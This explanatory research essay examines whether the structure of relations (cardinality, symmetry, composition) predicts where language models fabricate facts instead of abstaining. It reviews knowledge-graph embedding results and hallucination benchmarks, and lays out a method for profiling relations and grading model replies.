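# Predicting where language models fabricate facts from the structure of relations

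## Facts as triples and what counts as fabrication

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can answer many factual questions from what they learned in training, without looking anything up. When a model lacks a fact, it can say that it does not know, or it can make up an answer and present it as true. Models make up answers to some questions far more often than others, perhaps partly because of the kind of fact the question asks for. Facts about family, for example, involve relations with different structures. A person has one mother but can have any number of children. Marriage goes both ways, so if Ann is married to Ben, Ben is married to Ann. Someone's grandmother can be worked out from two facts about parents. Researchers who build programs to fill gaps in databases have sorted relations by such properties for more than a decade, because their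 programs make different errors on different types. Researchers have only more recently asked whether the same types predict where a language model will make up a fact.

### Triples and relations

A triple is a fact written as (subject, relation, object), such as (Paris, capital of, France) or (Marie Curie, born in, Warsaw). A knowledge graph is a database of triples. Most simple factual questions can be written as a triple with one slot empty, so "Which instrument did Glenn Gould play?" becomes (Glenn Gould, played, ?).

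Relations fall into four classes by cardinality, which is how many objects a subject can have under a relation and how many subjects can share an object. Three further properties, called relation patterns, describe how some triples imply others. *HousE* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) credits the cardinality classes to a 2013 paper on knowledge graphs and the patterns to one from 2019. The table gives an example of each type and a relation that seems to qualify but doesn't.

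| Type | Meaning | Example | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-to-one | Each subject has one object, and each object one subject | Capital of: Paris and France | Date of birth: a person has one, but thousands of people share it |
| One-to-many | A subject can have several objects, but each object has one subject | Mother of: a woman can have several children | Parent of: each child has two parents, so this is many-to-many |
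| Many-to-one | Many subjects share an object, but each subject has one object | Born in: London has many natives, each with one birthplace | Citizen of: some people hold two passports |
| Many-to-many | Subjects can have several objects, and objects several subjects | Acted in: films have casts, and actors make many films | Lies in constellation: each star belongs to only one |
| Symmetric | If it holds from A to B, it holds from B to A | Spouse of | Brother of: Tom is Mary's brother, but Mary is not Tom's |
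| Inverse | The relation read from object to subject | Child of, as the inverse of parent of | Child of, as the inverse of mother of: Tom is his father's child too |
| Composed | Follows, always or usually, from chaining two other relations | Nationality, from birthplace and the country of that birthplace | Friend of: a friend's friend may be a stranger |

These classes are approximate. South Africa has three capitals, but "capital of" is still classed as one-to-one. The class can also depend on the period considered. A company usually has one chief executive at a time but several over its life, which is why Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* that an answer about a CEO can differ from the reference answer and still be valid.

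Composed relations need the most care. In *Knowledge Graph Embeddings*, a survey of the database work, Niu (2024) infers directly that Tom is British from the facts that he was born in London and that London is the capital of Britain. The inference is probably right, but since 1983 being born in Britain has not by itself made someone a citizen. A model that combines the two facts and gets Tom's nationality wrong has made a bad inference from real knowledge, which is different from having no relevant knowledge.

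Cardinality also depends on the direction of the question. "Who is Anna's mother?" has one answer, but "Who are Anna's children?" uses the same sort of triple from the other end, and the answer may be nobody, one person or six people. Reversing a many-to-one relation makes it one-to-many, so the cardinality label has to apply to the question as asked, with the named entity as subject and the missing one as object. "Nobody" is easy to overlook as an answer because a childless person never appears as a parent in a list of parents and children. But "Anna has no children" is a specific claim, and a language model can make it up just as it can make up names.

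### Four outcomes of a question

Suppose someone asks a model without a search tool who the violinist Yehudi Menuhin's father was. The model may correctly answer Moshe Menuhin. If it has that fact stored but gives another name, that is a wrong answer from faulty memory. If it has no knowledge that supports any name but states one as fact anyway, that is a fabrication. The model may also abstain, which here means declining to give a specific answer for lack of information, not refusing a dangerous request. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) call this "knowledge refusal" in *Do I Know This Entity?*.

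The condition about search matters because web search often helps chatbots decline to answer questions about things that do not exist, probably by returning no results. Jung and Gonen (2026) observed this in *PhantomBench*, a test built on more than 60,000 invented terms and names.

In Lu and colleagues' test, one answer to the Menuhin question was "Salomon Menuhin", a name that belongs to no publicly known person. This looks like a fabrication, but a single wrong answer can't show whether the model lacked the fact or failed to retrieve it. In *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) asked a model each question six times. They treated a fact as missing if the right answer never appeared and as known if it appeared every time. Then they asked the known questions again with altered prompts, some containing typos or wrong examples and one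 adding just an instruction to be factual. Between 4% and 24% of the answers were now wrong. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, had correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but it switched to the Arctic fox when instructed to be factual.

Simhi and colleagues then added a line to the prompt asking for precise answers despite any flaws in the text. Depending on the model and the prompt, this corrected between 9% and 51% of the errors where the model had the fact, but never more than 3.2% of those where it lacked the fact. Better prompting can bring out a fact the model has, but when the fact is missing, the model needs an outside source or should abstain.

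In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) make the test practical by rephrasing the question about ten times without adding hints. If any version gets the right answer, the model has the fact, and they call the original error a "semantic illusion", meaning a wrong answer from faulty memory. If every version gets a confident wrong answer, they call the error a confabulation, which is close to fabrication. The count of confabulations is an upper limit, because another phrasing might still get the right answer.

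Kim and colleagues' labels differ from the definition of fabrication in one respect. If a model answers a question confidently and wrongly, and never gets it right, but expresses uncertainty under some other instruction, they label the question as uncertainty. This choice affects many cases. Adding one instruction that invited "I don't know" cut confabulations from 36% to 4% of the questions the models had got wrong. But a user who never sends that instruction still receives the confident, invented answer, so a label meant to predict what a model will do in use should depend on its reply under the prompt in use.

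Some replies fit none of the four outcomes neatly:

- A hedged guess ("I'm not sure, but maybe Salomon") names a specific answer without giving it as fact. Kim and colleagues count it as expressed uncertainty. It is neither a fabrication nor an abstention, and whoever grades the answers needs a rule for it beforehand.
- A lucky guess counts as correct even though no knowledge lies behind it. Ferrando and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their own data. Invented subjects remove it, since there is no right answer to hit.
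- An abstention can carry an invention along with it. Jung and Gonen checked 64 abstaining replies by hand and found false or made-up claims in 11 of them. One model declined to confirm a fictitious "Delta Air train crash" and then described a different incident, also untrue.

### Two kinds of ignorance

A model can lack a fact because it learned nothing about the subject, or because it learned about the subject but not that particular fact. Lu and colleagues give examples of both. One model named "Golan Vekstein" as chief executive of Dalete Systems, a company the researchers had invented. Menuhin is a famous musician, but a model may not have learned his father's name. Lu and colleagues point out that a fact about a familiar subject can be missing either because the triple never occurred in the training text or because it occurred and the model did not retain it. These two causes can't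 be told apart from outside the model.

An unknown subject should be the easier case, because a model could detect it from the name alone. Ferrando and colleagues found evidence of such a mechanism in Google's Gemma 2 models, where some internal signals respond almost exclusively to names the model can recall facts about, and others to names it can't. When they strengthened the "unknown" signal in the smaller model, it declined to answer nearly all of 100 questions. When they strengthened the "known" signal instead, the model made up an answer to a question it had previously declined, about a nonexistent basketball player named Wilson Brown.

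Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes something similar in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model declines to answer by default, but recognising a familiar name switches that default off. This can happen even when the model has no other facts about the person, and it then confabulates. If this account is right, the model may be more likely to fabricate facts about someone whose name it merely recognises than about someone wholly unknown to it.

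Measurements show that a language model can be familiar with a name without being reliable on facts about it. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026) studied a family of Polish language models and found that simple statistics on their internal activity separated familiar from unfamiliar names almost perfectly at every model size. Reliability on facts about familiar athletes, however, ranged from 0 of 42 in the weakest case to 19 of 42 in the strongest. Although the models' internal activity showed which names were unfamiliar, they answered "I don't know" only twice in 2,520 replies.

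Recent commercial models also sometimes fail to detect that a subject is unknown. In *When the Text Is Silent* (2026), Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna claimed to recognise between 14% and 20% of made-up names, compared with about 5% for Claude Sonnet 5.5. Error rates were higher for slightly altered versions of real names. Gemini mistook 95% of them for the real person, and Claude mistook 66%. Invented test subjects therefore need names that are clearly different from famous ones, or the model may answer about the real person instead.

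The wording of a question also affects how often models fabricate. Jung and Gonen found that six open models invented content in 16.2% of replies when asked whether a made-up thing existed, and in 33.4% when asked what it meant. The second question presupposes that the thing exists, as does nearly every question built from a triple.

### Where a model errs and where it invents

How often a model fabricates depends on what it does when it has no answer, so low accuracy alone doesn't show where fabrication is most common. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each described the subject correctly 38.80% of the time, but Llama gave a false description in 30.00% of cases and Gemma in 58.67%. Abstention accounts for the whole difference, since Llama declined to answer roughly 31% of the questions and Gemma fewer than 3%.

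Stronger models show the same split. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, asked models 6,000 hard questions without tools and told them to answer only if confident. OpenAI's GPT-5 tied for the highest accuracy, at 39%, but on the questions it failed to get right it gave a wrong answer 81% of the time. Claude 4.5 Haiku managed only 16% accuracy and had a rate of 26% on the same measure. Those models are now old. In the December 2026 standings of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.2 leads on accuracy with 79%, while Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest rate of wrong answers in place of abstentions, 4%, and third place on that list goes to LFM3-1.7B, a very small model. (Artificial Analysis counts every wrong answer, so faulty memory is mixed in with fabrication.)

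The same thing can happen between relations within one model. Suppose a model is asked 100 questions about who designed a building and 100 about the year it opened. On architects it gets 30 right, gives 7 wrong names and abstains 63 times. On years it gets 75 right, gives 20 wrong dates and abstains 5 times. The model is less accurate on architects. But if all the wrong answers are fabrications, it invented an architect in 7 of the 70 cases where it lacked the answer, and a year in 20 of 25. A developer who trained it to be more cautious about architects would be targeting the relation where it fabricates less.

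The hypothesis under test is that when a model lacks a fact, the structure of the relation predicts whether it will fabricate or abstain. Structure means cardinality in the direction of the question, and whether the relation is symmetric, has an inverse, or follows from two others. Lu and colleagues test a related idea, that the deciding property is relational linearity. This measures how well one affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a fixed shift) turns the model's internal representation of a subject into that of its object, for all subjects of the relation. They reason that if one map works for every star and its constellation, the model can apply it to a star nobody has named and still get a plausible constellation. Without such a map, the model can't produce an answer as readily, so abstaining should be easier.

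Differences in fabrication rates between relation types may have simpler explanations than structure. Astronomers recognise only 88 constellations, so a model is more likely to guess a constellation correctly than a chief executive, who could be almost anyone. Some relations also appear far more often than others in training text. If fabrication rates no longer differ between relation types after controlling for the range of possible answers and how often such facts appear in training, then structure has no predictive value of its own.

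## What knowledge graph completion found about relation structure

Knowledge graphs have large gaps. *Knowledge Graph Embedding for Link Prediction* (Rossi, Firmani and colleagues, 2020) reports that Freebase, a database of general facts that researchers long used for experiments, had no place of birth for over 70% of the people in it. Knowledge graph completion fills such gaps using the triples already in the graph. A program called a link predictor takes a triple with one empty slot, such as (Lil Wayne, born in, ?), and ranks every entity in the graph as a candidate for that slot.

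Most link predictors store each entity and each relation as a vector, or list of numbers, and combine these vectors with a fixed formula. The formula limits which relations a predictor can represent, so researchers can often work out from the formula where the predictor will make mistakes.

### One vector for each relation

*Translating Embeddings for Modeling Multi-relational Data* (Bordes, Usunier and colleagues, 2013) introduced TransE, the simplest of these programs. TransE scores a triple by adding the relation's vector r to the subject's vector h and measuring the distance from the result to the object's vector t. The smaller the distance, the more plausible the triple.

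Suppose the vectors have only two numbers, with Paris at (1, 2) and "capital of" equal to (3, 1). Their sum is (4, 3). France, at (4.1, 2.9), is much closer to that sum than Germany, at (5, 1), so France ranks higher. The same vector (3, 1) also has to lead from Berlin to Germany and from Tokyo to Japan. Bordes and colleagues used vectors of 50 numbers for their Freebase data.

The vectors start out random. During training, the program takes a true triple and swaps its subject or object for a random entity, which gives something like (Paris, capital of, Mozart). It then adjusts the vectors until the true triple's distance is smaller than the false one's by a set margin.

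Because all subjects share one relation vector, TransE can predict facts that are missing from the graph. But the sharing causes trouble for three kinds of relation. If h + r equals t exactly for every true triple, then:

- In a one-to-many relation, a subject h has two objects, t₁ and t₂. Both equal h + r, so t₁ = t₂. Niu gives the example of British cities, where London and Liverpool end up with almost the same vector.
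- In a symmetric relation, h + r = t and t + r = h. Adding these equations gives 2r = 0, so r = 0. Ann and her husband Ben then sit at the same point, and "spouse of" has the same vector as every other symmetric relation.
- In a composed relation, x + r₁ = y and y + r₂ = z, while x + r₃ = z. It follows that r₃ = r₁ + r₂. No entity appears in this equation, so if the rule holds for one person, it holds for everyone. If "nationality" equals "born in" plus "located in country", Bruce Willis, an American born in Germany, comes out as German.

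Training never reaches exact equality. *PairRE* (Chao, He and colleagues, 2020) describes the looser condition that applies in practice, which is that every true object has to lie within a fixed distance of h + r. *Jaws* and *Jurassic Park* can therefore have different vectors although Steven Spielberg directed both. But the region has a fixed size, so the more films a director has made, the harder it is to fit them all in while keeping their vectors distinct.

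### Accuracy by cardinality

Bordes and colleagues tested TransE on FB15k, a subset of Freebase with 14,951 entities and 1,345 relations. For each of 59,071 triples, they hid one entity and then the other, and counted how often TransE ranked the missing entity in its top ten. They first removed any other answers that the database listed as correct, so that ranking another of Spielberg's films above the hidden one did not count as a mistake.

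To assign cardinality, they labelled a relation's object side "one" if it averaged fewer than 1.5 objects per subject, and "many" otherwise. They labelled the subject side the same way, using the average number of subjects per object. The table also includes later results from Sun, Deng and colleagues (2019), who reported in *RotatE* that they had retrained TransE with a method that gave more weight to false triples that scored well.

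| Relation class | Missing slot | Valid answers | TransE (2013) | TransE (retrained) | RotatE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-to-one | Subject | One | 43.7% | 89.4% | 92.2% |
| One-to-one | Object | One | 43.7% | 87.9% | 92.3% |
| One-to-many | Subject | One | 65.7% | 97.2% | 96.7% |
| One-to-many | Object | Many | 19.7% | 67.1% | 71.3% |
| Many-to-one | Subject | Many | 18.2% | 56.7% | 60.2% |
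| Many-to-one | Object | One | 66.7% | 96.4% | 96.1% |
| Many-to-many | Subject | Many | 47.2% | 88.0% | 89.3% |
| Many-to-many | Object | Many | 50.0% | 91.0% | 92.2% |

In one-to-many and many-to-one relations, the original TransE was more than three times as accurate when the missing slot had one valid answer as when it had many. Only the direction of the question changed, while the triples and vectors stayed the same. Three other models in the 2013 comparison had the same asymmetry, although they used different formulas for relations. Better training raised accuracy everywhere, but gaps of 30 to 40 percentage points remained.

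But the number of valid answers can't explain the whole table. Many-to-many relations have many valid answers in both directions, yet the original TransE did slightly better on them than on one-to-one relations. One likely reason is the amount of training data. Sun and colleagues counted about 1,100 training triples in FB15k for each many-to-many relation and only 21 for each one-to-one relation.

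Rossi and colleagues separated two effects that cardinality combines. They compared 16 link predictors and counted, for each test question, how many training examples had the same answer and how many other valid answers were in the training data. If the question is Barack Obama's nationality, every other American in the training data is an example with the same answer, "USA". If the question is which person has American nationality, with Obama as the hidden answer, those Americans are other valid answers. Accuracy was nearly always higher when more examples had the same answer, and often lower when there were more other valid answers. The drop occurred even though Rossi and colleagues, like Bordes and colleagues, had removed the other known valid answers from the ranking.

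Some of the apparent errors may also be correct answers missing from the database. Researchers can remove only the alternatives they know about, and a slot with many valid answers can have more unrecorded ones. FB15k is also too easy. Sun and colleagues cite a 2015 finding that a program could infer almost 81% of the test triples from another triple linking the same two entities, often the same fact in reverse. High scores on FB15k therefore don't always show that a program can infer new facts.

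### Changing the formula changes the errors

*Embedding Entities and Relations for Learning and Inference in Knowledge Bases* (Yang, Yih and colleagues, 2014) introduced DistMult, which multiplies vectors where TransE adds them. It multiplies the first numbers of the subject, relation and object vectors together, then the second numbers, and so on, and sums the products. Many different object vectors can give the same high total, so the objects of a one-to-many relation no longer have to lie close to one point. On the more common relations in FB15k, DistMult put the right object of a one-to-many relation in its top ten 46.7% of the time, compared with 17.4% for Yang and colleagues' version of TransE.

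But multiplication gives the same result in any order, so DistMult always gives (Paris, capital of, France) and (France, capital of, Paris) the same score, in effect treating every relation as symmetric. Sun and colleagues explain that this often does little harm on Freebase because the reversed triple is easy to rule out. DistMult scores (Obama, nationality, USA) and (USA, nationality, Obama) equally, but a country can't have a nationality. The flaw matters more when both entities are the same kind of thing, as in "parent of" and in nearly all of WordNet, a database of relations between words. On one WordNet test, Rossi and colleagues found that DistMult ranked the right answer first 72.6% of the time, compared with 94.3% for RotatE.

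RotatE represents entities with complex numbers, which can be pictured as arrows on a plane, and a relation turns each arrow by a fixed angle. Applying a symmetric relation twice must return each arrow to its starting position, so the angle must be 0 or 180 degrees. Half-turns allow Ann and Ben to have different vectors, whereas TransE's zero vector forces theirs to be the same. An inverse relation turns the arrows back by the same angle, and composing relations adds their angles.

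The difference shows up on WN18RR, a WordNet test with many symmetric relations. Rossi and colleagues found that TransE ranked the right answer first only 3.1% of the time, compared with 42.6% for RotatE. The two were close in how often they ranked it in the top ten, at 52.4% and 57.4%. They saw a similar pattern on Freebase and attributed it to crowding, where a near-zero relation vector puts all the plausible answers close together, so the right one is nearby but rarely first. The subject itself may also rank above the right answer, since adding zero to a word's vector returns the same vector.

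RotatE still has TransE's problem with one-to-many relations, because rotating a subject's vector also gives a single point. PairRE, a model from Chao and colleagues, gives each relation two vectors, one that multiplies the subject's vector and one that multiplies the object's. When a subject has many objects, small values in the second vector bring the multiplied object vectors close together for that relation only, while the original object vectors can stay far apart.

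A relation type that is hard for one program may therefore be easy for another. Difficulty also depends on the data. Most of the 16 programs in Rossi and colleagues' comparison handled symmetric relations well on WordNet, but all of them did very badly on symmetric relations in FB15k-237, a version of FB15k without the reversed duplicates. This is probably because FB15k-237 leaves out training facts about any pair of entities that appear together in the test set. If a test question is who Ann's spouse is, and the answer is Ben, the training data won't include the fact that Ben's spouse is Ann, so a program can't use the symmetry of marriage to find the answer.

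### When a program applies a pattern too widely

RotatE can represent composed relations, but it can't restrict a rule to the cases where it is true. *Pattern Over-Generalization of Knowledge Graph Embedding* (Kim and Kim, 2026) shows that TransE, RotatE, PairRE and the newer program CompoundE have this problem. In each, the condition for a rule involves only the relations' vectors. One example that fits the rule exactly is enough to satisfy the condition, and the program then applies the rule wherever its premises hold.

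This property can be useful. Yang and colleagues extracted general rules from trained relation representations, among them the rule that people born in a country's cities have that country's nationality. But a program with this property has no way to distinguish a rule that usually holds from a coincidence. Kim and Kim illustrate this with four rules from FB15k-237:

| If | Then | Times the "if" part holds | Times the "then" part is also in the database |
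|---|---|---|---|
| A film's writer acted in another film | The other film is its prequel | 74 | 13 (18%) |
| A film has a prequel | The film's director acted in the prequel | 1,895 | 22 (1%) |
| An actor appeared in a film from some country | The actor has that nationality | 11,659 | 5,033 (43%) |
| A person was born in some country | The person has that nationality | 1,422 | 1,082 (76%) |

The first rule correctly makes *Rocky* a prequel to *Rocky II*, which Sylvester Stallone wrote after starring in *Rocky*. But it also makes *Death Race 2000* a prequel to *Rocky II*, because Stallone had acted in that film too. Kim and Kim call the two film rules "local" and the two nationality rules "universal". "Universal" overstates the reach of a rule that the data support only 43% of the time, even if missing entries account for part of the shortfall. Kim and Kim found that the relation vectors in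 a trained PairRE came close to satisfying the condition for all four rules. The program had learned the rule about directors, which had 22 examples, in the same way as the rule about birthplaces, which had 1,082.

To measure over-generalization, Kim and Kim took the conclusions that follow from the two film rules, left out those in the training data, and sorted the rest by whether the database listed them as true. Their over-generalization ratio is the average distance score of the true conclusions divided by that of the false ones. Lower is better, and a ratio near 1 means that the program gives true and false conclusions similar scores. TransE had a ratio of 0.927, so its distance scores for true conclusions were on average only about 7% lower than for false ones. The ratio was 0.921 for RotatE, 0.917 for PairRE and 0.910 for CompoundE.

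Kim and Kim's own program, PogRE, had a ratio of 0.869. It represents a relation mainly with a dense matrix, a grid of numbers in which every number of the subject's vector can affect every number of the result. To see why this helps, let A be the matrix for the "if" part of a rule and B the matrix for the "then" part. An example with subject x gives Ax = Bx, so the two matrices agree in the direction of x but can still differ in other directions. Each further example makes them agree in another direction, provided its subject's vector is not a combination of the earlier ones. If vectors have d numbers, A and B must be identical after d such examples, and the rule applies to every subject. (PogRE also shifts and rescales vectors, which raises the number of examples needed to d + 1.) In TransE the corresponding equation is x + r₁ + r₂ = x + r₃, where x cancels out, so the rule applies to every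 subject after one example.

With a dense matrix, a rule therefore extends gradually to more subjects as examples accumulate. Kim and Kim used vectors of 1,500 numbers on FB15k-237, so a rule is guaranteed to apply to every subject only if it has 1,501 independent examples. Even the birthplace rule has fewer. PogRE can still apply a rule to subjects whose vectors resemble those in the examples. Extending rules gradually matters for many of them, because about 65% of the composition rules Kim and Kim found in FB15k-237 had ten examples or fewer, and 26% had just one.

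The improvement in the ratio is hard to interpret, because the ratio depends on the overall size of the distances. A program that put every true conclusion at distance 9 and every false one at 10 would rank them perfectly and still have a ratio of 0.9. Ranking accuracy is a better guide, and PogRE's lead on it is small. On FB15k-237, its mean reciprocal rank (the average of 1 divided by the right answer's position) was 0.369, compared with 0.357 for CompoundE.

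PogRE also relies on the number of examples, which is an imperfect guide to whether a rule is true. Marriage is always symmetric, but FB15k-237 has only 342 examples of it. On a group of Freebase relations like marriage, where a valid rule has few examples, PogRE had a mean reciprocal rank of 0.150, below CompoundE's 0.166. PogRE also scored lower than CompoundE on relations in another database where a rule had many examples but did not hold in general.

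### What may carry over to language models

Link predictors can produce a plausible answer from the relation with little help from the subject. In examples from Bordes and colleagues, even TransE's wrong answers were the right type of thing. For the positions on Costa Rica's football team, it listed forward, defender, midfielder and goalkeeper, followed by the baseball positions pitcher, infielder and outfielder. For Lil Wayne's birthplace, it correctly gave New Orleans, followed by Atlanta, Austin, St. Louis and Toronto.

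A model also needs few examples of a relation to produce answers like these. Bordes and colleagues trained TransE on part of their data, then gave it ten examples of each of 40 new relations without changing any entity's vector. TransE ranked the right answer in its top ten 18% of the time.

In their work on relational linearity, Lu and colleagues hypothesize that something similar happens in language models. A model might also apply a rule too widely, such as the one that infers nationality from birthplace.

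This algebra does not apply directly to language models. TransE's symmetric relations have a zero vector because Bordes and colleagues chose to represent each relation by addition. Language models have no such formula for relations. They learn from text, where the same fact may appear in many wordings, some people are mentioned far more often than others, and a fact is sometimes explicitly described as unknown. Whether a language model handles a relation with one map for all subjects should therefore be measured for each relation.

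TransE and PogRE can't attempt a question about an entity that was absent from training, because they have no vector for it. A language model can process any name, including an invented one, and give an answer.

The biggest difference from language models is that a link predictor never abstains, because it answers with the highest-scoring entity and there always is one. Standard tests hide only facts that exist, so they never include a question like "Who are Anna's children?" about a woman with none. Training has no category for "unknown" either. Cao, Fang and colleagues (2022), in *Knowledge Graph Embedding*, explain that researchers usually treat the triples in the database as true and a random sample of the others as false, because they have no reliable list of false facts.

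A developer could make a link predictor abstain whenever its best score is below a threshold. Some programs also leave candidates out. AnyBURL, which uses explicit rules instead of vectors, ranks only entities that at least one rule supports. But Rossi and colleagues needed complete rankings to compare programs, so they gave the entities AnyBURL left out a score of zero.

Fabrication rate is fabrications divided by fabrications plus abstentions. Link predictors never abstain, so their rate is 100% on every relation, and their results show differences between relation types only in accuracy. A language model could fabricate either more or less on the relations where link predictors are more accurate. Link predictors are most accurate when a slot has one valid answer and many subjects share it, as with the object of "born in". When a language model doesn't know where someone was born, common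 birthplaces could make it easier to invent an answer than to abstain. Fabrication would then be most frequent where link predictors are most accurate. But it could also be most frequent where they are least accurate. If someone asks for the children of a woman the model has no information about, almost any first name would sound plausible.

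## How to describe a relation in numbers and test it for fabrication

To find the relations on which a language model fabricates most, a tester needs a numerical profile of each relation and a count of the model's replies to questions about it. The tester should make the profile first, because someone who has already seen the fabrication rates may sort the relations to fit them.

### Profile the relation

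To profile a relation, a tester collects a sample of subjects and their objects, for instance from the public knowledge graph Wikidata. Suppose the relation is "plays instrument" and the sample contains ten people. Four play the piano, two play the violin, one plays the cello, one plays the flute, and two play no instrument.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Objects per subject | Triples ÷ subjects with at least one object | 8 ÷ 8 = 1 |
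| Subjects per object | Triples ÷ different objects | 8 ÷ 4 = 2 |
| Share of the commonest answer | Triples with that object ÷ all triples | 4 ÷ 8 = 50% |
| Entropy | −Σ p ln p, where p is each object's share of the triples | 1.21 |
| Effective number of answers | e raised to the power of the entropy | 3.4 |
| Share of subjects with no object | Subjects without an object ÷ all subjects | 2 ÷ 10 = 20% |

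The first two measures give the cardinality class. With the cut-off of 1.5 that Bordes and colleagues used, this relation is many-to-one. But the average can fall below the cut-off even when some subjects have several correct answers. If 90 people play one instrument and 10 play five, the average is 1.4 and the relation counts as many-to-one. It helps to also record the share of subjects with exactly one object, as Veseli, Singhania and colleagues (2023) did for 41 Wikidata relations in *Evaluating Language Models for Knowledge Base Completion*.

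Entropy measures how widely the answers spread. The four instruments have shares of 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.125. Multiplying each share by its natural logarithm, adding the results and dropping the minus sign gives an entropy of 1.21. The effective number of answers is e to the power of 1.21, or about 3.4, so the instrument is about as hard to guess as one drawn from 3.4 equally common instruments. If a hundred subjects have a hundred different fathers, each father's share is 0.01 and the effective number of answers is 100.

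The share of the most common answer shows how often a model would be right if it always gave that answer, which the effective number does not. A model that always answers "piano" is right half the time, while a guess among 3.4 equally common instruments would be right only about 30% of the time.

Several of these measures depend on sample size, so relations are comparable only when their samples are about the same size. When each subject has one object, a hundred subjects can't yield more than a hundred effective answers, so the figure for fathers is only a lower bound. With a thousand subjects, it would rise to nearly a thousand, while the figure for constellations still couldn't exceed 88. "Father" also looks one-to-one among these hundred people because the sample happens to contain no siblings. In one older test set, the average relation had 150 different objects for 767 subjects. In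 a much larger sample of the same 41 relations, Veseli and colleagues found an average of 17,300 objects for 72,113 subjects.

The share of subjects with no object is the hardest number to get, because a blank in a database can mean either "none" or "not recorded". When Veseli and colleagues examined Wikidata, it had about 265,000 native-language entries and no entry for another 7.9 million people, nearly all of whom must have had a native language. For a relation such as "has child", where "none" is a common answer, a tester has to look up a random sample of the blanks by hand.

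Some evidence suggests that the answer space matters more than the cardinality class, at least for accuracy. Veseli and colleagues tested BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, on all 41 relations. BERT did worse on relations with higher entropy and on those with more distinct objects. Its results were only weakly related to the share of subjects with a single object. However, BERT had no way to abstain, so this evidence doesn't extend to fabrication.

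### Choose the subjects

Invented subjects give the cleanest measurement, because every specific answer about them is a fabrication. Lu and colleagues used 200 questions about invented subjects for each of 15 relations. They checked all 3,000 against Wikipedia and Wikidata and found problems with only five.

The way a tester makes up names may affect how often a model treats them as real. In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) asked 13 models to describe things that do not exist. They made some names by recombining words from the real names of animals, plants, bacteria and medicines. For the others, they had language models invent businesses, events and products. OpenAI's GPT-4o treated 66% of the recombined names as real, but only 19% of the others. The two sets differed in method and the kind of thing named, so either difference could explain the gap.

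A comparison between two relations has the same weakness if one is tested on invented companies and the other on invented people. Where possible, a tester should test several relations on the same invented subjects. For example, the tester can ask for one invented person's father, birthplace, native language and instrument.

Even then, a name may reveal more about some relations than others. Veseli and colleagues found that BERT could often predict facts it had probably never read, such as that the film *Il mio paese* is in Italian. If a model says that the native language of an invented "Giulia Ferranti" is Italian, it is making a reasonable guess from real knowledge about names, but stating it too confidently. If it gives her father's first name, that answer is much closer to pure invention. Testing invented names from several languages would at least show how much the answers depend on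 the name.

Questions about invented subjects can't show whether a model abstains too much, because a model that replied "I don't know" to everything would have a fabrication rate of zero. Bang and colleagues therefore also asked questions with answers in Wikipedia, which most models learn from. Llama-3.1-8B treated 13% of the nonexistent things as real, but it declined 83% of the answerable questions. Mistral-7B, a model of similar size, treated 86% of the nonexistent things as real and declined 8% of the answerable questions.

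Real subjects also cover the case where a model knows the subject but not the particular fact. However, it is hard to tell which facts the model lacks. *MAPLE* (Joo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) searched the public training data of the model OLMo2 for 3,254 facts from Wikipedia and found sentences stating 1,303 of them. The model had a chance to learn those facts, but the others may have appeared in different words, so a failed search doesn't prove that a fact is missing from the data.

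Outsiders can't search the training data of most commercial models, so they have to ask the same question repeatedly to find out whether a model can produce a fact. Joo and colleagues looked at questions that a model first got wrong but then got right at least once in 30 further attempts. Twenty attempts were enough to identify about 90% of them. A tester who asks only two or three times will count as missing many facts that the model could have produced.

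A full test therefore uses invented subjects to measure the fabrication rate, and real subjects to measure accuracy and how often the model declines questions it could have answered.

### Ask the questions and grade the replies

The prompt should allow the model to abstain, in the same words for every relation. Jackson and colleagues invited abstention, whereas Lu and colleagues asked only for a single short phrase, which neither invites nor forbids "I don't know". Because the prompt affects the overall rates, it is worth running the questions with both kinds of prompt to see whether the same relations have the highest fabrication rates.

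When there are thousands of replies, testers usually have another language model grade them. Lu and colleagues checked 200 of their grader's decisions by hand and agreed with all of them. Bang and colleagues found that their grader was right about 97% of the time on whether a reply was an abstention, and about 96% of the time on whether an answer was false. Such small error rates matter little if the errors are spread evenly across relations, but they may not be, because some kinds of answer are harder to grade than others.

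A relation with numerical answers can look more prone to fabrication than one with names just because near misses count as wrong. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) revises a set of short factual questions that OpenAI published in 2024, and it accepts near misses for some numbers. One question asked how many UN Volunteers served in 2019. The reference answer was 8,282, and a model that answered 8,333 got no credit under the old grading instructions. The revised version accepts anything from 8,199 to 8,365. The margin is about 1% for medium-sized quantities and 5% for very large ones, but small counts must match exactly.

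For relations with several objects, a tester needs a separate grade for answers that are true but incomplete. Otherwise, the test may count omissions as fabrications. For example, if the question is who Barack Obama's children are, the answer "Malia" alone is incorrect under the grading instructions in *SimpleQA Verified*. A reply that names Malia and admits uncertainty about the other child is graded as not attempted. Neither reply contains anything false.

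Hedged answers also need their own grade, because they are neither fabrications nor abstentions. Haas and colleagues treat a hedged reply as an answer if it settles on one candidate, and as an abstention if it lists several without choosing. Grading hedged replies separately lets a tester calculate the rate with them counted as answers or as abstentions.

It also helps to save the answers along with the grades. If a model places 150 of 200 invented landmarks in the United States, then the United States is its default answer for the relation, and the grades alone would not show this.

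### Choose the denominator

Suppose a model answers 100 questions about which country a landmark is in and 100 about who someone's father was, all with real subjects.

| | Landmark's country | Person's father |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 80 | 30 |
| Wrong | 15 | 20 |
| Abstained | 5 | 50 |
| Accuracy: correct ÷ all questions | 80% | 30% |
| Answered-case accuracy: correct ÷ (correct + wrong) | 84% | 60% |
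| Wrong ÷ (correct + wrong) | 16% | 40% |
| Wrong ÷ (wrong + abstained) | 75% | 29% |

The model is more accurate on countries than on fathers by either measure. But when it fails to give the right country, it gives a wrong one three times out of four, whereas it usually abstains when it can't name the father.

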